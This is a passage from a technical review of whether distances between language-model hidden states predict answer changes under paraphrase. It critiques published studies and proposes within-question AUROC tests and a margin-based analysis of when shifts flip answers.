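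Sun and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the largest version's vectors for 300 randomly chosen examples. The new instructions overlapped the familiar ones on MMLU, but the two groups lay further apart on BIG-bench. Accuracy also fell less on MMLU, so they suggested that the new MMLU instructions were more like the familiar ones and that this probably explained the model's apparent robustness there.

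Besides making the plot, they measured in the full space the average distance from each new instruction's vector to that of the nearest familiar instruction. The table gives these distances and the loss of accuracy for the 11-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Tasks | Distance, 11B | Accuracy loss, 11B | Distance, 3B | Accuracy loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 points | 22.2 | 0.6 points |
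| BIG-bench question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 points | 22.4 | 3.0 points |
| BIG-bench yes/no classification | 25.3 | 2.0 points | 30.1 | 5.5 points |
| BIG-bench classification with several categories | 26.1 | 2.8 points | 26.0 | 3.5 points |

For the larger model, distance and loss have a correlation of 0.88, but this is based on only four points. If there were no relationship and the values followed a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four points, so one at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. Sun and colleagues' own regression of accuracy loss on distance had a p-value of 0.08, and they call the relationship relatively weak.

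The smaller model's correlation is also 0.88, but its distances follow a different pattern. Question answering has the largest distance of the four groups in the larger model and almost the smallest in the smaller model, while the accuracy loss is about 3 points in both. In the smaller model, MMLU and BIG-bench question answering have nearly the same distance, but the loss is five times as large on BIG-bench question answering. The t-SNE plots also differ, with the familiar and new MMLU instructions less mixed in the smaller model. The two correlations aren't independent evidence, since both models were tested on the same tasks and instructions.

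Sun and colleagues measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one, whereas a paraphrase test measures the distance from a rewording to its original. The nearest distance tends to shrink as the number of familiar instructions grows, and there were 50 for question answering but only 18 for yes/no classification. This difference can't explain the 37.9 for question answering, but it makes comparisons between task types less reliable.

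On BIG-bench, the groups of instructions differed in specificity as well as wording. The familiar instructions were general, such as "pick the correct option". The students wrote equally general instructions for MMLU, but separate ones for each BIG-bench task. Some of the extra distance on BIG-bench may therefore reflect added information about the task.

Another of their experiments suggests that familiarity itself matters. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger model scored 57.4% with familiar instructions for the wrong task and 56.8% with newly written instructions for the right one. Overlap with familiar instructions therefore needn't mean that the model represents a shared meaning.

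### Counting boundary crossings after PCA

Some researchers also use PCA as a step in a measurement, where the discarded directions affect a number instead of a picture. Vijayaraj (2025), in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, edited clinical notes to see whether the edits moved the notes' vectors across a boundary between diagnoses. The edits masked medical terms, negated findings, replaced terms with synonyms or changed numbers. The method for artificial notes had four steps:

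1. Run each note through ClinicalBERT, a small medical language model, and average the token vectors in the last layer, giving 768 numbers.
2. Fit PCA to 100 unedited notes and keep enough components for 90% of the variance, usually 30 to 40.
3. Train a classifier on the reduced vectors to predict which of seven diagnoses each unedited note has.
4. Apply the same PCA and classifier to the edited notes, and count how often the predicted diagnosis changes.

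The reduction can raise or lower this count. The classifier's input changes only by $V^{\top}(h'-h)$, so movement in a discarded direction can't change its prediction. A hundred notes vary in at most 99 directions, so PCA fitted to them has no information about the other 669. Masking, for instance, inserts a placeholder that probably appears in none of the unedited notes. If the placeholder moves the vectors in a new direction, PCA removes that movement and the notes look more stable than they are.

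The reduction can also create crossings. Suppose notes differ a lot in style but only slightly in the feature that separates two diagnoses. If PCA keeps the stylistic difference and drops the diagnostic one, the classifier must rely on any link between style and diagnosis. An edit that changes only the style may then cross the boundary in the reduced space, even though a classifier using all the dimensions would have given both versions the same diagnosis. Repeating the count with 50%, 90% and 99% of the variance, and with no reduction, would show how much the count depends on the amount of variance kept.

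The published figures don't resolve the question, because the reported "flip rate" doesn't match its definition. It is 91% for unedited notes, where it should be 0%, and it falls to 35% when every medical term is masked. Parts of the paper describe it as agreement between the classifier's diagnoses and those of the language models under test, which fits the numbers better. If that is what it measures, replacing every term with a synonym, the edit most like a rewording, reduced agreement from 91% to 73%.

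Even a correct count would describe only ClinicalBERT. The diagnoses came from other models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors Vijayaraj did not examine. The study also found only a weak relationship between how far ClinicalBERT's vectors moved and changes in diagnosis, perhaps partly because separate models made the diagnoses.

### Drawing the plot

A plot is more informative if it shows which copy belongs to which original and gives the eye something to compare the distances with. The following procedure does both:

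1. Use the same layer, token position and corrections as for the distance measurements.
2. Fit PCA to the originals alone, then apply it unchanged to every other input.
3. Join each original to its rewordings with lines.
4. Add unrelated inputs and meaning-changing edits, with different markers, and join each edit to its original in another colour.
5. Redraw the plot with other seeds, settings and methods.
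6. Check every pattern that survives against distances in the full space.

In the first step, it helps to check for unusually long vectors, because a few can dominate a PCA plot. Ning and colleagues found that vectors at the first token of a text were far longer than the others in the middle layers of both models. They often left these out, or scaled every vector to length 1. Scaling hides changes in length, so a researcher who does this should report those changes separately.

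Fitting PCA to the originals keeps the rewordings from influencing the axes and lets the researcher plot several kinds of rewording from one model on the same axes. Standard t-SNE has no formula for adding new points to a finished plot, so the researcher has to run it on all the inputs together, and the rewordings then affect the layout. With nine versions of each question and a perplexity setting of about 8, the plot may break into one small island per question even if the questions are barely further apart than their rewordings. Drawing the plot both with and without the comparison inputs helps.

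The lines joining each original to its rewording matter because the two clouds of points can overlap perfectly even when every rewording sits beside the wrong original. In a PCA plot, a long line shows that the vector moved. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the length of a line means little, and it is more useful to check whether the line stays within a small group of neighbours.

For PCA, redrawing also means plotting components beyond the first two. Ning and colleagues kept six and plotted all 15 pairs. For t-SNE and UMAP, redrawing means changing the random seed and the number of neighbours. Researchers should report the settings they tried, since a plot chosen from 20 because it looked stable is weak evidence of stability.

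De Bodt and colleagues recommend giving both axes the same scale, so that the plot doesn't stretch distances in one direction. PCA axes should state their share of the variance, while t-SNE and UMAP plots should have no tick marks, because tick marks would suggest that readers can measure distances between clusters. They also recommend reporting a measure of quality, such as the share of nearest neighbours that the plot preserves.

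### Reading the plot

De Bodt and colleagues treat plots as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests. The table applies this to the patterns a researcher is most likely to see.

| Pattern | What it can suggest | What it cannot establish | Check in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lines in a PCA plot | Rewording changes little in the directions where originals differ most | That the whole displacement is short | Normalised displacement |
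| Copies beside their originals in t-SNE or UMAP | Copies are among their originals' nearest neighbours | That unrelated questions are much further away | Recovery rate and normalised displacement |
| Rewordings in a cluster of their own | They share a shift, perhaps due to style or length | That the shift is large | Length of the average displacement, relative to the baseline |
| One copy far from its original | An unstable representation or a flawed paraphrase | Which of the two it is | The pair's distance, and a reading of both texts |
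| Meaning-changing edits further out than rewordings | The vector responds more to meaning than to wording | That the difference holds for new questions | A paired test on separate questions |

None of these patterns can establish that the model's answers stay the same, because the plot doesn't include the answers.

Colouring the points by topic can also hide mismatches between originals and rewordings. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions on 20 topics, and the researcher gives each topic its own colour. The plot shows 20 neat clusters, each containing originals and rewordings of the same colour. It would look just as neat if every rewording had landed on a different question from the same topic, and the recovery rate for the nearest neighbour would then be zero. For example, the Alaska question's paraphrase could lie on top of the Louisiana question, and both points would have the colour for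 history.

To check whether a plot shows more than topics, the researcher can redraw it with each original joined to a rewording of a different question on the same topic. If these mismatched pairs look as close as the true ones, the plot shows only that rewording doesn't change the topic. In the full space, the researcher can do the same check by using distances between different questions on the same topic as the baseline.

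## Checking whether larger distances go with worse answers

Distances and plots describe a model's vectors, so a claim about robustness also has to be checked against the model's answers. Several studies have done this, with mixed results. Some compare the loss in answer quality across questions, while others compare it across models or kinds of damage. A relationship found at one of these levels may not hold at another.

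### The distance to the worst paraphrase

Fu and Barez used RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them. Llama-2-13b-chat answered every version, and a reward model, trained to score responses, rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The best score among versions of the same request could be twice the worst.

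For each request, they measured the distance between the original and the paraphrase that got the worst answer. Requests with a larger distance tended to lose more quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The relationship between distance and loss is weak. With 100 requests, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52. If the distances and losses followed bell curves, then in a random pair of requests, the one with the larger distance would also have the larger loss about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

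The correlation also uses one point per request, so it doesn't compare the paraphrases of a request with one another. Open-ended requests, for instance, might have both larger distances and more variable scores. That would produce a positive correlation even if distance didn't predict which paraphrases of a request get worse answers.

Fu and Barez also report that the worst paraphrases were further from their originals than average, but they averaged the distances between pairs of paraphrases, not the distances from the paraphrases to the original. Suppose that ten paraphrases each lie 3 units from some common point, in directions at right angles to one another, and the original lies 4 units from that point in a direction at right angles to all of them. Any two paraphrases are then about 4.2 units apart, while every paraphrase is 5 units from the original. The worst paraphrase is further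 from the original than the average, but so is the best one. This could easily happen if GPT-4's paraphrases share a style that the original lacks. A fairer test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the average distance of the other nine from the original.

Cao and colleagues (2024), who introduced RobustAlpaca in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had been less hopeful about using the model itself to find bad prompts. As Fu and Barez summarise their results, PCA of the hidden states could hardly detect the worst prompt, and neither could the model's own preferences, perplexity, or a related score based on the least probable tokens. The worst prompt also differed between models, so no property of the text alone could identify it for every model.

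The two findings are compatible. PCA can miss a harmful shift, and distance uses extra information because it compares each paraphrase with a known original. A correlation of 0.36 across requests is too weak to identify the worst of ten prompts reliably, even if the same relationship held within each request.

### Including the answer in the vector

Yu and colleagues took factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly in their original wording and compared paraphrases that led to a wrong answer with paraphrases that didn't. They used two distances, both at layer 18 of 36. The first was the distance between the original question and the paraphrase. For the second, they appended the model's answer to each question and compared the vectors at the end of the combined texts.

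Once the answers were included, the failing paraphrases were further from their originals than the harmless ones were. Adding the answers increased the distance for most failing paraphrases, but reduced it or left it nearly the same for most harmless ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that a paraphrase with the same meaning can still cause the response to drift.

But this difference arises partly because the answers differ. A failing paraphrase by definition has a different answer from its original, while a harmless one usually has the same answer. The vectors are taken at the last token of the combined text, which belongs to the answer, so for a failing paraphrase the two vectors often come from different words. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "Greek" and two paraphrases led to "film" and "English". The vectors at "Greek" and "film" would probably be far apart even if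 the model had represented the original question and the paraphrase identically.

The result therefore doesn't show that failing paraphrases move the representation of the question further. Researchers also can't use this distance to predict a failure, because they need the answer to calculate it. They could use the distance between the questions alone, but Yu and colleagues give no correlation or AUROC for how well either distance separates the two groups.

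A simple control would show how much the answer contributes to the distance. The researcher takes two copies of the original question, adds "Greek" to one and "film" to the other, and measures the distance between them. If it is as large as the distance for the failing paraphrase, the rewording added little.

Yu and colleagues also traced a few failures through the layers, comparing the probabilities of the first tokens of the correct and incorrect answers. In the later layers, the probabilities increasingly favoured the correct answer with the original question, but shifted towards the incorrect one with the paraphrase. At the final layer, this difference again follows from choosing failures, since the model always produced its most probable token. The earlier layers are more informative because they can show where the two questions begin to lead to different answers.

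### Comparing whole models

The highest correlation comes from Usama and Chang, who compared 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added 20 system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's message, to 100 queries. They used CKA to compare each layer's vectors for the same query with and without a system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95, and measured the depth of the change as the share of changed layers.

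They measured behaviour by how diverse a model's responses were across the 20 prompts, with less overlap in the responses' wording giving a higher score. Depth and diversity had a Spearman correlation of 0.761. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, 69% of layers changed and the diversity score was 0.683, while in SmolLM2-1.7B the figures were 4% and 0.493.

This is evidence that models whose representations change in more layers also vary their responses more. It isn't evidence that those models are fragile, because the prompts were meant to change the output, whereas a paraphrase should leave it the same. One prompt was an instruction to answer as a Shakespearean actor in iambic pentameter, and a model that ignored it would appear stable.

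Each point in the correlation also represents a whole model, so the correlation can't show which prompt will change a given model's answer most. Sun and colleagues' regression has a similar limit because it compared groups of tasks. The 17 models are also not independent, since six belong to the Qwen 2.5 family and all six have depths of about 20% or less.

A smaller problem is that the paper reports a correlation of 0.745 with a p-value of 0.009 for the 14 models below 32 billion parameters, but 14 models would give a p-value of about 0.002. The reported value is what 11 models would give. The same is true of the p-value for the correlation without the prompts that specify an output format, which is 0.645. The relationship would probably hold after a correction, but readers can't tell which models these figures include.

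The choice of measure matters even more. Across Usama and Chang's comparisons, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance (the difference that remains between two sets of vectors after the rotation that best aligns them), but only 0.03 with cosine similarity. A relationship between CKA and behaviour is therefore almost no evidence that cosine similarity would show the same one, and a paraphrase study that uses cosine can't cite the 0.761 in support.

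Usama and Chang also intervened in the models on ten coding queries. They overwrote the vectors at the five layers with the lowest CKA, using vectors from a run without the system prompt, and then did the same at the five layers with the highest CKA. In 16 of the 17 models, overwriting the low-CKA layers, which the system prompt had changed most, altered the amount of code in the output more than overwriting the high-CKA layers. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the comparison is biased toward this result, because restoring vectors that the system prompt hardly altered can't do much.

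In Labiosa and colleagues' typo experiment, by contrast, restoring a single layer tended to help least at the layers where the vectors had moved most. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to which layer to repair.

### Unequal attacks on digit classifiers

In one set of 48 small networks, accuracy and distance appear to rank defences in opposite orders. Ismalej and colleagues trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits. Three trained only on clean images. The other 45 trained on images altered by one of three attacks at one of five strengths, with three random seeds for each combination.

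All three attacks use the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would increase the network's error. They differ in how they scale it:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount $\varepsilon$.
- The $\ell_2$ attack scales the gradient so that the whole change has a chosen length.
- The $\ell_\infty$ attack, as Ismalej and colleagues define it, changes the most sensitive pixel by $\varepsilon$ and the others by proportionally less.

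Ismalej and colleagues first tested each defended network against the attack it had trained on. The $\ell_\infty$ networks were the most robust by this standard, losing 8.9 percentage points of accuracy at the second-highest strength, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM networks and 22.0 for the $\ell_2$ networks. Yet the $\ell_\infty$ networks' vectors moved furthest on average across all three attacks, by 0.153 of the baseline distance.

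The contradiction comes largely from the unequal attacks. FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ attack used the same $\varepsilon$, about 0.063 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But FGSM applied that change to most of the image, so its total change averaged 1.33 in length, compared with 0.32 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Even the undefended networks lost only 12.7 points to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 59.7 to FGSM. The $\ell_\infty$ networks had therefore passed a much easier test, but their average displacement included the harder attacks.

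Every network in the table faced the same FGSM attack at this strength. The displacements are in the coordinates of the paper's plots, where two clean images are typically about 0.03 apart.

| Training | Accuracy lost to own attack | Accuracy lost to FGSM | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | – | 59.7 points | 0.0082 |
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 18.6 points | 0.0044 |
| $\ell_2$ | 22.0 points | 23.1 points | 0.0051 |
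| $\ell_\infty$ | 8.9 points | 37.8 points | 0.0060 |

Accuracy loss and displacement rank the four kinds of training the same way under the common attack. The $\ell_\infty$ networks also look stable under their own attack, with a displacement of 0.0027, compared with 0.0044 for the FGSM networks under theirs. So the contradiction appears when one measure uses each network's own attack and the other uses all three attacks.

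The two measures still don't change in proportion. At the highest strength, $\ell_\infty$ training reduced the accuracy lost to FGSM by 16% and displacement by 28%, relative to the undefended networks. FGSM training reduced the accuracy loss by 62% and displacement by 50%. A given reduction in distance can therefore correspond to very different gains in accuracy.

Another difficulty is that the plotted distances depend on the plotting method as well as on the classifier. Ismalej and colleagues reduced 64-dimensional vectors to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which builds a network of neighbours and arranges the points to reflect the routes between them. The method also linked each clean image directly to its altered copy, with a stronger link for closer pairs, and these links affect the final distances too.

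For the undefended networks under FGSM at the second-highest strength, 87% of altered images had their original among their ten nearest clean neighbours in the full space, but only 25% did in the plotted coordinates. A researcher who used only the plotted coordinates would wrongly conclude that most altered images no longer had their original nearby. Distances that are to be compared with a model's behaviour should therefore be computed from the full vectors.

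### When a longer distance means more robustness

In a study of galaxy images, the more robust classifier had the larger distances. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify simulated galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. They trained a second version with domain adaptation, in this case a penalty that made the overall distributions of vectors for low-noise and high-noise images similar.

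Ćiprijanović and colleagues then searched for single-pixel changes that would make the networks misclassify an image. Of 150 images, 136 changed class under both training methods. For these, the average distance between an original and its altered copy was 16.8 with ordinary training and 38.1 with domain adaptation. They take the larger distance as a sign of robustness.

Treating a longer distance as better makes sense in this comparison because every altered image had already crossed into the wrong class. How far an image had moved by then is a rough guide to how far away the boundary was. In a paraphrase test, the researcher chooses the rewordings without looking at the model's answers, so the distance measures how far a given change moves the vector, and a shorter distance is usually better.

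Raw distances can't show whether the galaxy classifier improved, because domain adaptation may simply have enlarged every distance in the network. The search for a damaging pixel needed more steps after domain adaptation, which is some direct evidence of improvement, but it still succeeded on 91% of the images.

The noisy images are a more direct counterexample, because they were included whether or not they changed class. With domain adaptation, the average distance between the low-noise and high-noise versions of an image rose from 20.2 to 29.7, while accuracy on noisy images rose from 43% to 66%. With ordinary training, the noisy images clustered in one region, and the network classified most of them as mergers. Domain adaptation spread them among the correct classes, which moved many of them further from their low-noise versions. Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn that other data may behave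 differently, since the change in distance depends on where the noisy images lay initially.

### Different measures, different rankings

Chan and colleagues compared how six kinds of text damage affect GPT-2, using 300 passages. They measured how much the model's continuation changed, as the share of characters or tokens that would need editing, and how improbable the text was under the model. The table shows the results with 30% of the text altered.

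| Damage | Change in continuation | Improbability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

The two output measures rank the six kinds of damage differently. Random characters changed the continuation most, but random tokens made the text least probable, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.49. A researcher therefore has to decide which behaviour matters before asking whether distance predicts it. Neither column measures whether an answer is correct, because the passages contain no questions.

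Among the internal measures, CKA between clean and damaged text was lowest for random characters and typos, which matches the change in continuation, and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. Chan and colleagues also estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring vectors vary. Random tokens increased it most, while random characters and typos reduced it in the early layers.

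Only the random-token and shuffling changes are certain to keep the number of tokens the same, so the low CKA scores for the character and typo changes could partly reflect misaligned tokens. Five of the six changes damage the text instead of rewording it, so the results are better evidence of problems with the measures than of how models handle paraphrases.

In a similar case, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (*Cracks in Embeddings*, 2026) tested four models that turn chest X-rays into vectors, with a small classifier on top that predicts disease. When they changed the brightness or contrast of the images, cosine similarity to the original was often lowest at the first of four levels of change, while the classifier's AUROC kept falling until the last.

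The first level of change moved the vectors most and did the least harm, but it wasn't the mildest level. It multiplied brightness by 0.3 or contrast by 0.2, while the second used 0.6 and 0.4. The levels run from strong reductions to strong increases, so there was no reason to expect similarity to fall steadily. Vector distance and prediction quality still don't match, because the darkest images had the least similar vectors and the brightest had the worst predictions. However, the classifiers had little accuracy to lose, since their AUROC scores were only 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images.

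### Running the check

These studies suggest a stricter test, in which the researcher predicts which rewordings of a question will change the model's answer.

1. Write at least eight rewordings of each question and check that they keep the meaning.
2. Record the model's answer to every version, and mark each rewording according to whether its answer differs in substance from the original's.
3. Measure each rewording's distance from the original before the model begins its answer.
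4. Split the questions into two groups, keeping all versions of a question together. Use one group to choose the layer, token and distance formula.
5. On the other group, test whether distance ranks answer-changing rewordings above harmless ones within each question.
6. Repeat the test with simple predictors, such as perplexity and the number of edited words, and see whether distance improves on them.

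The meaning check matters more here than in an ordinary distance test. A flawed paraphrase that asks about Louisiana instead of Alaska may move the vector a long way and will correctly change the answer. Enough of these paraphrases would make distance seem to predict fragility very well. Reviewers should read the pairs whose answers changed, mixed in with other pairs, without knowing the distances.

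The researcher should treat "Russia" and "the Russian Empire" as the same answer to the Alaska question, but count a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as a change. Separately recording whether each answer is correct also helps, since a user cares more about lost accuracy than about instability. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher should also ask the original question several times to see how often the answer changes without any rewording.

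**Comparing within questions.** Suppose the Alaska question has five rewordings at distances of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12, and the answer changes for those at 7 and 12. Pairing each answer-changing rewording with each harmless one gives six pairs. The answer-changing rewording is further from the original in five of them, so the AUROC within this question is 5/6, or 0.83. The final score is the average of these AUROCs over all questions that have both kinds of rewording.

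Pooling rewordings across questions can give a very different result. In a hypothetical set of questions, half are hard and half are easy. Rewordings change the answer 50% of the time for hard questions and 10% of the time for easy ones, and rewordings of hard questions always lie further from their originals. Within each question, distance is unrelated to whether the answer changes. The AUROC within questions is then 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.74. The pooled figure is higher because distance separates hard questions from easy ones, which may be useful but doesn't show that distance helps identify which rewordings of a question change its answer.

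If typos cause both larger distances and more errors than paraphrases do, a test that combines the two will show a relationship between distance and errors even if distance doesn't predict errors among the paraphrases alone. The researcher should therefore test each kind of change separately.

A strong model can leave few useful questions. If each rewording has an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, only about 15% of questions with eight rewordings will have any change, so 1,000 questions would leave about 150 for the comparison. Real failures tend to cluster in the same questions, which would leave even fewer.

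**Adding simple predictors.** Heavy editing can both lengthen the distance and increase the risk of an error, so distance may only be an expensive way to count edits. A logistic regression can separate their contributions:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_1 D_{ij} + b_2 P_{ij} + b_3 E_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that rewording $j$ of question $i$ changes the answer, $D_{ij}$ is the rewording's distance divided by the baseline, $P_{ij}$ is the change in log perplexity, and $E_{ij}$ is the number of edited words. The term $a_i$ accounts for whatever makes all rewordings of a question likely to change the answer. Conditional logistic regression estimates the three $b$ coefficients without estimating $a_i$. Ranking the rewordings of a new question doesn't require $a_i$ either, because it is the same for all of them.

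The researcher fits the equation once without distance and once with it, then compares the two fits on the held-out questions. If the AUROC within questions rises only from 0.64 to 0.65, distance adds little, even if it reaches 0.62 by itself. Resampling whole questions gives an interval for the improvement.

Simple predictors may be weak and so easy to beat. Cao and colleagues had little success with perplexity. Yu and colleagues found that failing and harmless paraphrases overlapped heavily in length and in the depth of their grammatical structure, though the failing ones were slightly longer and more complex on average. The margin of the original answer is another natural predictor to include, because a small shift can overturn a narrow lead.

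A researcher comparing models instead of rewordings should give each model the same questions and rewordings. Attacks tailored to each model can differ in strength, as the digit classifiers show, so the researcher should also report how much they change the input. The sample size in this comparison is the number of models, not the number of rewordings.

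## Accounting for the direction of the shift and the margin of the answer

Whether a shift changes an answer depends on the direction in which the vector moves and on how close the answer already was to changing. Distance measures neither, which is one reason it predicts changed answers so loosely.

### The linear case

Suppose a linear readout chooses between answers A and B by computing a score from the representation $h$:

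$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The answer is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative, and the margin is the size of the score. If rewording shifts the representation by $\delta$, the new score is

$$s(h+\delta) = s(h) + w\cdot\delta$$

An answer of A therefore flips only if $w\cdot\delta$ is below $-s(h)$. Only the part of the shift that lies along $w$ matters, and the part at right angles to $w$ can be any length without affecting the score. Since $w\cdot\delta$ can't be larger in size than $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, the answer is certain to stay the same if

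$$\|\delta\| < \frac{|s(h)|}{\|w\|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $h$ to the boundary where the two answers tie. A displacement shorter than this cannot flip the answer, whatever its direction, but a longer one might.

For example, take $w=(1,0)$, $b=0$ and $h=(2,5)$. The score is 2 and $w$ has length 1, so the safe distance is 2.

| Shift | Length | New vector | New score | Answer |
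|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 6 | (2, 11) | 2 | A |
| (2.1, 0) | 2.1 | (4.1, 5) | 4.1 | A, by a wider margin |
| (−2.1, 0) | 2.1 | (−0.1, 5) | −0.1 | B |

The longest shift changes nothing, while the two shorter ones have equal lengths and opposite effects.

With more than two options, each competitor has its own margin and its own $w$, and the safe distance is the smallest ratio of margin to the length of $w$. The runner-up doesn't always have the smallest ratio. A competitor with a margin of 2 and a $w$ of length 1 has a ratio of 2, but one with a margin of 3 and a $w$ of length 3 has a ratio of only 1.

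In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to $w$. The vectors in Gemma 4 31B have 5,376 numbers, so a random shift typically has only about 1/73 of its length along $w$. The shift would usually have to be tens of times longer than the safe distance to flip an answer. This helps explain why the optimised image changes found by Szegedy and colleagues did more damage than much larger amounts of random noise.

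### When the readout is a deep network

At an intermediate layer of a language model, the readout is the rest of the network. For a very small shift, the gradient of the margin takes the place of $w$, as in the bound Liu and Chu derive. But the gradient changes as the vector moves, so dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives only an estimate of the safe distance.

That estimate can be badly wrong. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token vectors of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps, running the rest of the model from each point. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed near either end of the path but jumped in between. For pairs with similar meanings, it changed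 at a fairly steady rate. A gradient measured on the flat part of such a path is close to zero, so the estimated safe distance is very large even if the jump is nearby.

Sensitivity also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated vectors at an early layer without changing their length and measured the effect later in the model. By one measure, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. Directions associated with a single concept, such as gender or wealth, also had more effect than mixtures of two such directions. This second difference appeared in six models but was small: their typical fit implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a shift about 5% longer to match the effect of either direction alone.

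Later layers can also shrink a shift. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to a model's internal state and found that the state moved back towards its undisturbed direction over the following layers. The length of a shift at one layer therefore doesn't determine its length at the next, let alone its effect on the answer.

Finally, the vector at one token is only part of what the rest of the network receives. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two prompts with the same meaning. Liu and Chu set the displacement to zero by overwriting one prompt's vector with the other's. The gap fell to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 when they did it halfway through, and 0.73 at three quarters. The rest of the gap presumably came from the tokens they left alone, since making every token's vector identical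 would have removed it.

### Predicting which rewordings fail

Hu and colleagues, whose audit of the RUPBench rewrites appears earlier, ran the most detailed test of margin, distance and direction together. They paired 500 multiple-choice exam questions with six rewrites each and, for each model, kept the questions it answered correctly in their original wording. This left 399 questions and 2,394 rewrites for Qwen3-32B, which answered 193 of the rewrites incorrectly, and 428 questions and 2,568 rewrites for Gemma 4 31B, which answered 185 incorrectly.

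They read the vectors at the last token of the prompt. The margin comes from the logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct option and $z_j$ that of a wrong one, the margin is

$$M = \min_{j\neq y}\,(z_y - z_j)$$

Their first attempt applied the linear reasoning directly. At a layer halfway through Qwen, they multiplied each displacement by the gradient of each margin and checked whether the predicted drop in the margin exceeded the margin itself. It almost never did, even for rewrites that failed. When used to rank risk, the calculation had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original question's margin alone. The length of the displacement at that layer scored 0.462, slightly worse than guessing.

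They then measured how much the displacement grew between two later layers. With $\delta_a$ as the displacement at the first of these layers and $\delta_b$ as the displacement at the second, the growth is

$$G = \frac{\|\delta_b\|}{\|\delta_a\|}$$

A logistic regression combined the margin, the length of $\delta_a$ and the growth. It was tested on questions and kinds of rewrite that were not used to fit it. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen, which has 64 layers. Growth is measured from the previous layer in the study, so the row for layer 54 uses growth from layer 52.

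| Layer | Margin and displacement at this layer | Margin, displacement at the previous layer, and growth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 48 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 0.885 | 0.906 |
| 52 | 0.895 | 0.923 |
| 54 | 0.918 | 0.953 |
| 56 | 0.918 | 0.916 |

Distance therefore adds nothing to the margin at layer 40 but a good deal at layer 54. The 0.953 is somewhat inflated, because Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 to 54 after seeing these results. But the neighbouring rows also beat the margin alone, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. In Gemma, adding displacement and growth raised the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.910. The best result came between layers 38 and 45 of 60, earlier in the network than in Qwen.

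The original question's margin can't explain why one rewording fails and another succeeds, since both start from the same margin. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failing and successful rewordings, which gave 625 pairs. The failing rewording had the larger displacement at layer 52 in 68% of the pairs and the larger growth in 78%. Putting the two measures on the same scale and adding them ranked 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 62% when using only the kind of rewrite.

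This is better evidence for distance than a correlation across questions, such as the one Fu and Barez report. However, layer 54 is late in the network, so the vector there may already reflect the option the model is about to choose. In that case, some of the growth is a result of the changed answer rather than its cause.

### Results on new questions

Hu and colleagues next applied the fitted combined score, unchanged, to reworded questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading. For Qwen, the margin alone reached an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.926 for the combined score. The combined score also predicted an average failure rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 2.5%.

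Replacing growth with the displacement at layer 54 raised the combined score to 0.978, but this version was devised after the first result was seen. The two versions contain the same information, because the displacement at layer 54 is the earlier displacement multiplied by the growth. For Gemma, both versions were fixed in advance and scored 0.934 and 0.969.

All these figures are based on 15 failures in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. By a standard formula, an AUROC of about 0.93 to 0.96 from 15 failures has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. The ReClor results therefore can't show whether distance improves on the margin.

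A further experiment produced many more failures. A model reworded 241 new exam questions, the fixed score was used to select the riskiest rewordings, and the model reworded those again, for three rounds. Nobody looked at Qwen's answers to the rewordings until the search was over. Qwen failed on 20% of the final selection, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk control group.

Across all 4,335 rewordings with checked answers, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.797 for displacement and 0.740 for margin. The search was designed to collect rewordings with very high and very low scores, which makes ranking easier, but the combined score still reached 0.886 within the final selection alone. The combined score therefore helps find fragile rewordings of new exam questions, even though its predicted failure rates were wrong on ReClor.

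### Splitting the shift

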